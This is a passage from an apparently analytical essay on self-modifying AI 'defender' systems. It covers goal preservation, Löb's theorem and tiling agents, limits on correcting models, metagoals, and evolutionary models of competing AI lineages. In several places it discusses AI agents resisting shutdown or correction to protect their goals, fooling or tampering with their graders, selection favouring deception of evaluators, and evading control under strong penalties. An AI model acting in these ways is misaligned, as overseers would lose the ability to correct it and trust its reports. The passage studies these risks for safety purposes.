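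### How small errors can grow

No real defender will be a perfect optimiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept Everitt's model but let the agent make small mistakes. Their $\epsilon$-optimiser makes choices whose expected value is at most $\epsilon$ below the best possible. They prove that, by step $t$, the expected loss from then on can be as large as

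$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

and that some agents come close to this limit. The first term grows exponentially, because $\gamma$ is less than 1. The second is the most there is to lose.

Discounting causes the growth. On the first night, the agent counts a loss of $\delta$ that begins on night $t$ as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. An agent that overlooks losses up to $\epsilon$ may therefore accept any plan with $\gamma^{t-1}\delta \le \epsilon$, so $\delta$ can be as large as $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$.

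Take a guard for which $\gamma = 0.9$, so a perfect record is worth 10, and let $\epsilon$ be 0.1, or 1% of that. The guard sets up a chain of successors, each of which hands over to the next. The first 44 versions stop every break-in, and all the later ones do nothing. On the first night, the guard values everything lost from night 45 onwards at

$$0.9^{44} \times 10 \approx 0.097,$$

which is within its tolerance. But anyone who relies on the guard on night 45 has lost all protection.

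An $\epsilon$-optimiser that can't rewrite itself is safer because it applies the same standard each night. On night 45, its choices would still be within 0.1 of the best possible. The first version of a self-modifying guard meets that standard only when judged from the first night, and its successors may not meet it at all. Weighting future nights more heavily delays the problem but doesn't remove it. If $\gamma$ were 0.99 and the tolerance still 1% of the total, the guard could work perfectly for 459 nights and then stop forever.

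Limited knowledge doesn't compound in this way. Tětek and colleagues consider perfect optimisers that have a slightly wrong utility function, a slightly wrong picture of the world, or a discount factor that is too low. Each chooses only successors that look at least as good by its own nearly correct knowledge, so the error stays the same size. If the guard's utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 each night, for example, it can lose at most

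$$\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma} = \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.1} = 0.2$$

out of 10, on the first night or the thousandth.

A constant loss can be very large. Suppose the right discount factor is 0.99 but the guard uses 0.9. The guard would prefer seven perfect nights followed by permanent failure to seven failures followed by permanent success. The first option is worth about 7 out of 100 under the right discount factor, and the second is worth about 93.

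These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that a typical agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can change itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. If overseers instead checked the guard every ten nights and restored it to within 0.1 of the best possible, the expected loss could never exceed $0.1/0.9^9 \approx 0.26$ out of 10. But an imperfect agent needs this correction most, and an agent that protects its goals has a reason to resist it.

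### Whether a capable agent would simply stop

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Omohundro. He thinks any sufficiently capable AI that people design will rewrite its own utility function and then do nothing. His example is a program that solves a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles. It scores 100 points for putting the tiles in order, minus one for each step. If the program can also edit its utility function, it can set its score permanently to infinity and leave the tiles where they are.

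Menezes argues that people can't prevent this, because a superintelligence will by definition find a way past any protection they invent. He calls the intelligence level at which this happens the protection limit. A system below the limit is dangerous in the usual ways, and one above it becomes inert. Stronger protection could therefore make things worse by giving the system more time to start an evolutionary process, whose products would have persistence as their main goal.

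His argument shows that the program could rewrite its utility function, but he gives it a motive only by scoring the rewrite with the new function. By the original function, spending one step on the rewrite and leaving the puzzle unsolved earns −1, far less than 98. The program in his example is a hedonistic agent, so his conclusion doesn't apply to every system with a utility function, though he claims it does. A realistic agent that could get past every protection would still have no reason to do so.

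Menezes could still be right about some AI systems. Everitt and colleagues warn that the usual way of building agents around rewards can produce hedonistic ones, though they are less sure than he is that such an agent would be harmless. Menezes's program has nothing left to gain once its score is infinite, but an agent that can score at most 1 per step gains more the longer it lasts, so it might fight anyone who tried to switch it off or restore its old goal.

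An inert defender would also be a disaster if people depended on it. Menezes thinks evolved systems would not become inert, so feral attackers would keep going after the defender stopped.

### Trained networks have no written utility function

All these models start with an explicit utility function, which a trained neural network doesn't contain. Training software computes a reward and adjusts the network's weights to increase it, but the finished network may never compute that reward. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* criticises the idea of an intelligent agent with one overriding goal and describes a mixture of values that need trade-offs. A defender with such a mixture might have no single standard for rejecting a rewrite, and it could let the balance among its values shift gradually.

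Clark's argument requires only that a system behave roughly as if it were pursuing a goal, whether or not anyone wrote the goal down. But Clark leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable, and behavioural tests can't settle this. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests saved versions of the language model OLMo-3 with a benchmark in which other models score its responses for signs of drives like those Omohundro described. The paper notes that a high score doesn't show that the model has a matching internal goal, or that the behaviour would persist in other settings.

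The warning about hedonistic agents applies best to AI defenders because it concerns how a system accepts changes, which engineers can inspect. Pu and colleagues note that when a system can revise its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may mean only that the test now measures something else. A self-improving defender could raise its score by dropping the hardest break-ins from its test set. Developers can prevent this by judging each new version with the old test, as the realistic agent does, though the old test will only approximate what they want.

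A bigger problem is that a network retraining its own weights can't reliably predict how the training will affect its values. It might lose them by accident even if it acts to preserve them, much like the ignorant agent. Even with better predictions, proofs about successors have their own limits.

Trained networks also make mistakes, so Everitt's guarantee doesn't cover them. Nobody knows whether their errors would grow as fast as Tětek's bound allows, because $\epsilon$ measures how far an agent falls short of maximizing a utility function that nobody has written down. A network could still neglect the distant future if its training mainly rewarded quick results.

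People correct a trained network largely by giving it examples, and self-modification could make examples less effective. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies when a self-modifying learner is still guaranteed to learn from a limited number of examples, whatever kind of data it meets. It proves that this guarantee holds only if the models the agent could turn itself into have a fixed limit on their capacity, which is roughly how many different patterns they can fit. A system with too much capacity could treat each correction as a separate exception and learn no general rule. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this result to safety and warns that changes that improve performance now can leave an agent unable to learn from later feedback.

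Today's large networks often learn general rules even when they have enough capacity to memorise their examples, so correction may still work without the guarantee. The proposed safeguard accepts a change only if the change clearly improves results on separate test data and keeps capacity below a fixed cap, though the cap could also block upgrades that a defender needs.

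## Formal limits on checking a rewritten successor

A defender trying to keep its goals still has to work out whether a proposed successor will keep them. This is hardest when the successor is smarter than the defender, and a defender with strong rivals will usually seek a smarter one.

### Approving a design without foreseeing its moves

The defender can't check a smarter successor by listing everything it would do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that if it could, it would already know the successor's moves, and the successor wouldn't be smarter. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than theirs. Vingean reflection is reasoning about such a mind in general terms,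 without predicting each action.

People can sometimes trust a system without being able to predict its exact actions. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't foresee its moves against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But the Alignment Forum's *Vingean reflection* explains that knowing how it searched through possible games gave them good reason to believe its moves would be aimed at winning and well chosen.

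A defender's successor would be much harder to check than a chess program's, because chess has exact rules and a clear winner. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone with an artificial general, and a defender of humanity would be closer to the general. Engineers could use existing techniques to verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general has to run a whole war and invent strategies nobody expected.

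People often use formal proof when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. A proof can cover every case, including those nobody thought to test. Theorists therefore asked what would happen if an agent accepted a successor only after proving it safe.

### What Löb's theorem rules out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied such agents in a 2013 draft and called them tiling agents, because a design that approves successors like itself repeats through time as a tile repeats across a floor.

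Suppose a defender acts only when it can prove from $T$, a fixed set of axioms and inference rules, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that thinks faster but also acts only on safety proofs in $T$. Approving the successor looks easy because the defender already relies on such proofs, so whatever the successor does should be safe.

But to turn this into a proof, the defender has to show within $T$ that $T$'s own proofs about safety are always right. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why it can't. Write $\Box P$ for "$T$ contains a proof of $P$", and $T \vdash P$ for the fact that $T$ proves $P$. Löb's theorem is

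$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } T \vdash P.$$

In words, $T$ can establish that its proof of a statement would be trustworthy only if it can already prove the statement.

The reason is a sentence that refers to itself. Take any update, and suppose $T$ can establish that if it proves the update safe, the update is safe. Logicians know how to construct a sentence $S$ that means "if $S$ has a proof in $T$, this update is safe". The argument then runs as follows:

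1. Suppose $S$ has a proof. $T$ can check that proof, so $T$ can also prove that $S$ has one.
2. By combining $S$ with the fact that $S$ has a proof, $T$ can prove that the update is safe.
3. $T$ trusts its proofs about the update, so the update is safe.
4. These steps show that if $S$ has a proof, the update is safe. That is exactly what $S$ means, so $T$ has now proved $S$.
5. $S$ therefore does have a proof, and it follows that the update is safe.

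A defender that trusted all its own proofs in this way would approve any update, even one that poisoned the water supply.

The theorem means that the defender can't meet its own standard of proof by trusting the successor's reasoning, even if the successor is safe. The defender would have to prove separately that each action the successor might take is safe, which would again require foreseeing them all.

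The defender can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the assumption that $T_n$'s proofs are right. A defender that uses $T_{100}$ can then approve a successor that uses $T_{99}$, which can approve one that uses $T_{98}$, and so on. Each version may be faster and better informed than the last, but it can prove slightly less. After a hundred rewrites, or a little over three months at one rewrite a day, the lineage reaches $T_0$ and has no more of these assumptions to give up. Starting with a stronger system only delays this.

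### Partial solutions and what they cost

One solution, called Marcello's waterfall after Marcello Herreshoff, is an endless series of proof systems, each able to prove that the next can be trusted, so the line of successors never has to end. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that an agent built this way can procrastinate forever. Because it trusts its successor to achieve the goal, it sees no need to act itself, and the successor can reason the same way. A defender might leave a known security hole open because it had proved that a later version would close it.

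A modified version, the consistency waterfall, avoids endless procrastination. But agents of both kinds can trust only successors that differ from themselves. If an agent has a strict safety rule and can't prove that its own future conduct will be safe, it may conclude that it should destroy itself. The waterfall agents avoid this only by rewriting themselves whenever they examine their own code, which is a drawback in a system that people are trying to keep stable.

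Another design, model polymorphism, lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself without constant rewriting and also avoids procrastination. However, the agent trusts the copy for only some of its goals, and only for future decisions. Suppose one copy of a defender has spent an hour proving that it is safe to block a program, and another copy faces the same choice. The second copy can see what the first decided, but it still has to redo the proof.

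Most of these agents can't rely on their own notes either. If an agent proves a difficult result and writes it in a notebook, a week later it can conclude that it once had a proof, but by Löb's theorem it can't conclude that the result is true. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested letting the agent act on such notes as if they were proofs. This solves the notebook problem but not the original obstacle. A defender that couldn't rely on its own earlier results, or share results among thousands of copies, would respond slowly to an attack.

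A commenter on the workshop summary thought that refusing to imitate a copy might be wise, because some version of the agent has to do the checking. Otherwise, a thousand copies might each approve an update because another copy had, without any of them examining it. The summary's reply was to let an agent imitate only a copy known to have decided for itself.

One objection to this work is that real AI systems don't reason like theorem provers. Fallenstein and Soares largely agree in a review introduced by MIRI's *New report* (2015). They call proof-based agents the best formal model available, but think real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on proofs. In a document published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a MIRI researcher adds that the systems MIRI has in mind needn't resemble theorem provers any more than people do.

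People trust arithmetic without proving that it is consistent, and a defender could likewise accept a successor on strong evidence. This would avoid Löb's obstacle, but every rewrite would carry some risk. Over a thousand rewrites these risks add up, as they do for R²AI, and no existing test of an AI system's goals is reliable enough to keep the total small.

### Agents that weigh probabilities

Most work on rational agents assumes that they maximise expected utility, which doesn't require them to prove anything about an action before taking it. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. However, Soares and Fallenstein report that many related obstacles carried over to early probabilistic logics. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Armstrong's observation. In its model, an agent trusts a later version of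 itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version when given the chance.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent doesn't know what its later self will choose, only the rule it will use to choose, so the result respects the Vingean principle. But the assumptions are strong:

- Each modification changes the agent's response to exactly one situation and can't force further modifications.
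- A modification is worth no more and no less than behaving in the same way without it, so the world doesn't reward or punish the agent for how it thinks.
- The agent can tell how good its best later choice will be, or overestimates it, before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

Demski and colleagues describe their proofs as preliminary sketches and the limits on self-modification as "obviously severe". A defender among rivals would also have trouble meeting the second assumption, since a rival that could read its code might attack it because of how it reasons. A modification in this model only forces certain behaviour, so it never makes the agent faster or more intelligent. The theorem gives an agent a reason to leave a good design alone, but it doesn't give a defender a way to check the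 upgrades it needs.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the third assumption. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choices by up to $\epsilon$, it will never prefer a modification by more than $\epsilon$. The error doesn't grow, although it can in Tětek's model of imperfect agents, but it still allows bad modifications unless learning shrinks it towards zero. Demski and colleagues doubt that an agent could learn much about permanent changes to itself, because it will never have seen all their consequences.

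Short tests can't fill this gap. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a coding agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to how well it can improve itself, so the best version today may not have the best descendants. They measured coding ability, but values could easily be harder to predict, because no test of values gives a result as clear as whether a program runs or crashes. Pu and colleagues warn that changing the procedure that governs later updates can also invalidate earlier verification. A defender that improved its own checking process would have to check the new process before relying on it.

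### Growing beyond the reach of correction

If nobody can prove that a successor is safe, people may still be able to correct it when it goes wrong, provided it can still learn from them. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* proves that this ability to learn is guaranteed only if the models the defender could turn itself into have a fixed limit on their capacity. Changes that improve the defender's performance may also keep raising its capacity, so making it more useful can conflict with keeping it able to learn.

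The standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can sort into two groups in every possible way. Suppose a defender gives each program a danger score and blocks everything above a threshold. By moving the threshold, it can block or allow any single program. But with two programs, it can't block the one with the lower score and allow the other, so this family of rules has a VC dimension of 1. If the defender could instead block everything between two scores, the VC dimension would be 2. Large neural networks have much larger VC dimensions.

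Let $u$ be the agent's rules for modifying itself, and let $\mathcal{G}_{reach}(u)$ be all the models those rules could ever lead to. The guarantee holds if and only if some finite number $K$ satisfies

$$VC(\mathcal{G}_{reach}(u)) \le K.$$

With enough examples, the agent will then very probably get close to the best model it can reach, whatever kind of data it meets. Without such a limit, two models might fit the same thousand corrections equally well, yet one might protect people in the next incident while the other abandons them. No fixed number of corrections can rule this out in every case.

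With a limit, the theorem also bounds how misleading the examples can be. If the agent learns from $m$ examples, the gap between a model's error rate on them and its true error rate is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$c_1\sqrt{\frac{K+\log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $c_1$ is a constant. When $K$ is large, the number of corrections has to grow in proportion to it. If a defender's capacity doubled every four months, people would need to supply about eight times as many corrections after a year to keep the same guarantee. If they supplied the same number as before, the possible gap would be nearly three times as large.

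So a defender may grow, but its own rules must never let its capacity exceed a ceiling. A very high ceiling satisfies the theorem but helps little if people can't produce enough corrections for a system that size. People could raise the ceiling in stages and gather new feedback each time, but the guarantee would then cover each stage separately, not the whole series of successors. The defender could also gain strength without gaining capacity, for example by running more copies or using faster chips. That might be enough for years, though a rival with no ceiling could eventually find strategies that the defender cannot represent.

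Correction depends on more than capacity. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* calls a system teachable if it can still absorb new human information after any modification it is allowed to make. A defender could lose this ability by discarding concepts it rarely needs for its task, such as consent. It could also come to give human corrections less weight than its score for stopping attacks. If each rewrite cut that weight by 10%, only about 12% would remain after twenty rewrites. The defender would still train on every correction and get better at stopping attacks, but the corrections would hardly change what it did.

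This can happen even if the defender doesn't want to resist correction, and tests of its present behaviour could easily miss the problem. Similarly, ordinary neural networks can lose the ability to learn from new experience during long training. The paper's small simulation shows that visible competence can stay almost the same while corrections become less effective. The paper proposes testing how a modified system responds to a batch of corrections, and reserving part of its capacity for future corrections so that ordinary training can't use it up. Both seem worth having in a defender, although the reserve would put it at a disadvantage against a rival that used its whole capacity for fighting.

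### Goals about how goals may change

Developers could also try to control how a defender's goals change instead of forbidding all change. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes metagoals, which are goals about how a system's other goals may change. A metagoal of goal stability steers the system towards a state where its main goals stay roughly fixed as it keeps rewriting itself. A metagoal of moderated goal evolution lets them change, but only gradually.

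Goertzel's 2011 proposal for an AI Nanny relied on strong inhibitions against altering its goals. He now doubts that immutable parts or guardrails would hold in a system at or above human level, because its adaptable parts would often find ways around the fixed ones, and it could ask, bribe or negotiate with people to change them. He also doubts that making one AI the guardian of another would work, since the guardian would itself need suitable motives. This is a serious objection to AI defenders in general. He would prefer to build metagoals into the system's whole way of thinking, so that it is motivated to manage its goals sensibly.

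His method for goal stability uses a theorem about contractions. Let $F$ be one round of self-modification, and let $d$ measure how different two versions of the system are. $F$ is a contraction if there is a number $c$ below 1 such that, for any two versions $x$ and $y$,

$$d(F(x), F(y)) \le c\,d(x,y).$$

Repeating a contraction brings the system closer and closer to a single point where further rewrites change nothing. If $c$ is 0.5 and the first rewrite moves the system by one unit, the second can move it by at most half a unit and the third by at most a quarter, so the total movement cannot exceed two units.

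But the resting point depends on the rewriting process, not on the starting goals. Let $x$ be the weight a defender gives to people's welfare, from 0 to 1, and suppose each rewrite turns $x$ into $0.5x + 0.2$. A defender that starts at 1 drops to 0.7, then 0.55, then 0.475, and settles at 0.4. One that starts at 0 rises to the same value. The goals become stable, but by then the first defender gives people's welfare less than half its original weight. Goertzel's full version uses probabilities and requires contraction only on average, but developers would still have to make sure the system settled on good goals.

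A different weakness of moderated change is that a limit on each step doesn't limit the total. If every rewrite may move the goals by 0.1 units, a thousand rewrites can move them by 100. Goertzel also considers systems in which the measure of change gradually evolves. If each version measured the same change as 10% smaller than its predecessor did, then after fifty rewrites a change almost two hundred times as large could still count as gradual.

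For some of his metagoals, Goertzel relies on Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that a resting point exists but gives no general method for finding it. The system would have to search for an approximate one by modelling how it would change. He argues that this would give it a high degree of self-understanding, which would help a defender judge its own rewrites. He says he has only sketched his proofs and that his approach is unlikely to provide absolute guarantees.

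In practice, he suggests a hybrid in which the system lets its goals evolve gradually when that seems feasible and holds them steady when too much is uncertain. It might allow faster change in particular circumstances, perhaps ones involving its survival or growth. That exception is dangerous for a defender, because its survival will often be at stake and a rival could deliberately threaten it to speed up changes to its goals.

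### Whether a defender's goals should stay fixed

Fixed goals are desirable only if they were right to begin with, and the first people to define "protection" for a defender will probably get part of it wrong. In 1919, the International Labour Organization adopted a convention that barred women from most night work in industry to protect them. Many countries later abandoned such bans as discriminatory. A defender that received its goals in 1919 and kept them perfectly might still be enforcing such a ban.

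A goal may also depend on a picture of the world that turns out to be wrong. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent whose goal concerns diamond, defined as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the agent later models the world with quantum physics, it has to work out what counts as an atom in the new model. Similarly, a defender that learned more about the human mind might have to reconsider what counts as harming someone, even if the wording of its goal never changed.

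Letting the defender's goals change gives rivals another way to attack. A rival that can't defeat the defender might try to convince it that protecting people means something else. Gradual change helps if people have time to notice a mistake and reverse it, but how much time they have depends on how often the defender rewrites itself. A limit of 0.1 units per rewrite keeps change slow if the defender rewrites itself once a year, but allows very fast change if it does so every minute. A yearly limit would suit human overseers better, since they can't review changes any faster when the defender rewrites itself more often.

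Developers might let the defender keep learning what people value while fixing the method by which it learns. Soares and Fallenstein warn that the defender would have a reason to protect a flawed method, just as it would protect a flawed goal. They prefer an agent that reasons as if it were incomplete and possibly flawed in dangerous ways, and therefore accepts correction from outside. They had no satisfactory formal account of such an agent.

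The case for letting goals change is therefore strongest when people make the decision. The defender could propose a new understanding of protection and wait for approval, while improving its speed and tools as fast as it needed to keep up with its rivals. The two kinds of change would be difficult to separate, because a more capable version may interpret the same goal differently. People would have to review some technical upgrades as carefully as changes to the goals, and under attack they would be strongly tempted to skip that review.

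## Mathematical models of defenders competing with other AI lineages

A defender could choose its successors perfectly and still fall behind lineages that devote no resources to protecting people. Researchers disagree about whether natural selection will act on real AI systems in this way, but models can at least show how fast selection would act and what might stop it.

### How a small advantage adds up

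Suppose 99% of AI systems are protective, meaning that they use some of their resources to keep people safe. The other 1% are careless. They spend nothing on safety and grow 5% faster per generation, where a generation is one round of copying and rewriting. If $x_t$ is the careless share after $t$ generations, then

$$\frac{x_t}{1-x_t} = \frac{1}{99} \times 1.05^t.$$

The careless systems reach half the population when $1.05^t = 99$, which takes about 94 generations. That is about three months at one generation a day, or 31 years at one every four months. With an advantage of 1% instead of 5%, reaching half would take about 460 generations.

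Protection could fail much earlier. If defenders need ten times the attackers' resources to hold them off, they lose that margin after about 47 generations, when careless systems are still only 9% of the population. The protective systems might be growing in number the whole time, so their owners could easily miss the danger.

### Steering resources to protective systems

People can reverse this result by favouring the protective type. If they gave protective systems 10% more growth each generation, the careless share would shrink from 1% to 0.1% in about 50 generations. But people can only do this if they can tell the two types apart.

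*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* works out how accurate they have to be. In its model, helping people costs a system a fraction $c$ of its growth. People reward a helpful system with probability $s$ and mistakenly reward an unhelpful one with probability $1-s$. A reward adds a fraction $B$ of normal growth. Helpful systems therefore grow in proportion to $1-c+sB$ and unhelpful ones in proportion to $1+(1-s)B$, so helping pays in normal times if

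$$(2s-1)B \ge c.$$

In the example above, $c$ is about 4.8%, because protective systems grow $1/1.05$ times as fast as careless ones. The reward people need to offer depends heavily on their accuracy:

| How often people judge a system correctly | Smallest reward that makes protection pay |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.8% of normal growth |
| 90% | 6.0% |
| 75% | 9.5% |
| 60% | 24% |
| 50% | No reward is large enough |

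Making society richer isn't enough for a defender to outcompete careless systems. If the extra wealth pays for more AI of every kind, those systems gain as much as the defender does without giving up anything to create that wealth.

Even without regular rewards, people could favour protective systems when choosing which to restore after a disaster. All the copies in a lineage may fail together, for example because they share a flaw, so helping people works like insurance for the lineage. Selection favours a lineage in which about 42% of the copies are helping people at any time if such failures happen in 2% of generations, people always judge correctly, and the lineage can't restore itself. This share is $p/c$, where $p$ is the chance of a failure.

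This incentive is fragile. With the same numbers, it disappears if people judge correctly less than about 77% of the time. It also disappears once the lineage's own ability to restore its copies reaches about 43% of what people can provide, no matter how well they judge. A good defender has to recover from attacks without waiting for help, so it would probably pass that limit early. A growing AI population also spreads human help more thinly, which weakens the incentive even if no system gets better at repairing itself.

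Someone also has to pay for checking the systems. If everyone benefits from better-behaved AI, anyone who skips the checking benefits for free, and checking may stop. A government could solve this at home by funding inspectors from taxes, but governments would also be tempted to rely on each other's inspectors.

Punishing careless systems also has a limit. In the model, when penalties are very strong and checks are imperfect, systems can gain more by faking good behaviour or evading control than by behaving well. If people lift their restrictions, the good behaviour gradually declines unless something else still rewards it.

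### Separating selection from drift

In the growth example, every system keeps its type. A self-modifying defender might also change its goals, so a model needs to track both changes at once. George Price, who studied the evolution of altruism, found a way to do this around 1970. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) gives a compact form of his equation:

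$$\text{change in } \bar z = S + T, \qquad S = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z), \qquad T = \operatorname{E}[\,w\,(z' - z)\,].$$

Here $z$ is any trait, such as the weight a system gives to people's safety, and $\bar z$ is its average over the population. In one generation, $\bar z$ changes by the selection term $S$ plus the transmission term $T$. A system's fitness divided by the average fitness is $w$, and the average trait of its successors is $z'$. $\operatorname{Cov}$ is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together, and $\operatorname{E}$ is an average over the population.

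The average changes partly because some systems leave more successors than others (the selection term) and partly because successors differ from the systems they came from (the transmission term). The selection term is negative if systems that care more about people grow more slowly. For self-modifying AI, the transmission term measures both drift through self-modification and deliberate changes to goals.

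If protective systems' concern for people is scored as 1 and careless systems' as 0, the average starts at 0.99. Selection lowers it by 0.0005 in the first generation. If each rewrite also makes a protective system care 1% less about people, this drift lowers the average by another 0.0099, about twenty times as much. But selection's effect grows as careless systems spread. It matches drift when they reach 20% of the population, and at 50% it lowers the average by two and a half times as much as drift does.

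The developers of a mostly protective population should therefore worry first about how self-modification changes their own systems, and more about rivals as those rivals spread. Fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. A singleton has no rival lineages to select against it, but its goals can still drift. Even if every defender's values were perfectly stable, making the transmission term zero, careless lineages could still take over.

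The Price equation can't predict any of this by itself, because it is a mathematical identity that holds whatever the numbers are. To use it, researchers would have to measure how much each version of a defender cares about people, which nobody can yet do reliably.

### A branching tree of programs

Biological mutations are usually small and random, so theorists can often treat evolution as a random walk. An AI system that designs its successor might deliberately change almost everything at once. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris adapts the mathematics to this case in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026). He models the possible programs as a branching tree, in which each program leads to possible successors and no lineage ever returns to an earlier program. A lineage is unlikely to run out of new programs, since the number of different programs that fit into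 one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

Let $Q_{nm}$ be the probability that program $m$ designs program $n$ as its successor, and let $f_m$ be its fitness, the computing resources that people give to its successors. If $y_m(t)$ is the amount of program $m$ running in generation $t$, then

$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t).$$

People control $f$ but not $Q$. They can refuse to run a design, but they can't make a program propose a better one.

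To measure a program's long-run success, Harris starts with one unit of program $n$ and counts everything descended from it after $s$ generations, $Z_n(s)$. The lineage exponent is

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s},$$

the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation in the long run. This kind of average punishes bad generations severely. A lineage that alternately multiplies by 1.5 and by 0.6 has an ordinary average of 1.05, but it shrinks by 10% every two generations because $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$. A defender that expanded quickly in quiet times and suffered heavy losses in each major attack could die out this way.

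A program that does poorly at first can also have the higher lineage exponent. Suppose defender A's lineage multiplies its resources by 1.10 every generation. Defender B's lineage multiplies its resources by 0.90 for ten generations while it rebuilds its design, and by 1.15 after that. After ten generations, B has less than a seventh of A's resources, and most owners would have abandoned it. If they kept it running, it would overtake A about 45 generations later.

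Harris proves that a successor can never have a higher lineage exponent than the program it came from, because the earlier program's total already includes everything its successors produce. But the exponent can fall, so one bad rewrite can cut a defender off from its best possible future unless a copy of the earlier version survives and develops differently.

### When fitness rises, and what it leaves behind

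Competition does not guarantee that AI systems become fitter. The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that average fitness never falls if offspring are identical to their parents, but Harris shows that this no longer holds when programs redesign themselves. In his simplest counterexample, each program has only one possible successor, and each successor is less fit than its predecessor. People can withhold resources from the bad designs, but they have no better ones to run.

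He finds two conditions that together restore the guarantee. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least a fixed chance $\eta$ of producing a locked copy of itself, which produces only identical copies. The population's average fitness then approaches the highest value that any lineage can reach.

To see why, suppose the highest reachable fitness is 1.20 and 5% of each program's successors are locked copies. The unlocked programs can multiply by at most $0.95 \times 1.20 = 1.14$ per generation, because the other 5% leave the group. Locked copies with a fitness of 1.19 multiply faster and never get worse, so they eventually dominate. If fitness had no upper limit, new designs could repeatedly overwhelm all the locked copies and then produce mostly useless successors.

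The theorem guarantees that locked copies are fit, but a fit system doesn't necessarily protect people. In the growth example, careless systems still reach half the population after 94 generations even if every protective system is a locked copy with perfectly stable goals. An archive of locked defenders would be a valuable backup, but people who restored one would also have to change what earns resources, or careless systems would spread again.

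Harris also points out that if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, an excellent average isn't enough, even when almost the whole population is near its best.

### Deception and objective tests

Harris also considers systems that gain resources both by being capable and by deceiving the people who evaluate them. He assumes fitness is the sum of the two contributions, $f = f_C + f_D$, and that capability and deception evolve independently. With locked copies and limited fitness, the population approaches the maximum of both.

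Suppose capability can contribute up to 1.10 to a system's fitness, and deception can add up to 0.10 more. The maximum fitness, 1.20, requires both. If 1% of the most capable systems were also fully deceptive, they would outnumber the honest ones after about 53 generations.

The result relies on the assumption of independence and might be weaker in practice. Deception could divert resources from other work, or a lineage that falsified its records might design worse successors because it learned from the false records. Selection might then favour less deception, though probably still some. *Evolving Deception* (2026) also treats deception as something competitive pressure can produce and stabilise in self-improving agents.

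Harris proposes allocating resources by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, rather than by human judgement. He accepts that systems might still exploit flaws in the test, but they would gain nothing by fooling human evaluators.

Parts of a defender's job suit this approach. An automated test can run a known attack against a repaired program and record whether the attack still works. Engineers can plant hidden intruders in a copy of a network and measure how long the defender takes to find them.

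Protection as a whole is much harder to score because success often means that nothing happens. Suppose defender A deters 90 of 100 planned attacks and blocks nine of the other ten, while defender B deters none and blocks 95. B blocks far more attacks, but five get past it and only one gets past A. Counting successful attacks would rank the defenders correctly only if both faced similar attackers. Owners could compare defenders fairly by assigning them at random to many similar company networks, but they couldn't do this for humanity because there is only one, and they couldn't learn from an attack that left no survivors.

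Objective tests also don't measure anything people can't express as a score. A defender selected only for blocking intrusions gains nothing by keeping hospitals running or respecting a vote to shut it down. If such behaviour is rewarded only by human judgement, selecting defenders without it would remove the pressure to deceive people, but also much of the pressure to care about them.

Automated tests can also be attacked. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* cites the 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which roughly 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. A defender skilled at breaking into hostile computers would be well equipped to do the same to its own tests.

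It might be better to keep human judges but show them only evidence that the defender can't edit, such as incident records from other organisations and complaints from the people it is supposed to protect. Deception would then bring less reward. If it added only 0.01 to fitness instead of 0.10, deceptive systems would need about 510 generations to become the majority. That might give people time to notice the deception, but selection would still favour it.

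### Refusing to deal with careless systems

In Harris's model, lineages never communicate, form alliances or fight. A defender would do all three, and cooperation could change the result of the growth example completely.

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies AI systems that need one another. Some grow barley and others grow hops, and they have to trade to make beer. Each then decides how much beer to give to people and how much to use to expand. People have no control after they write the systems' original principles.

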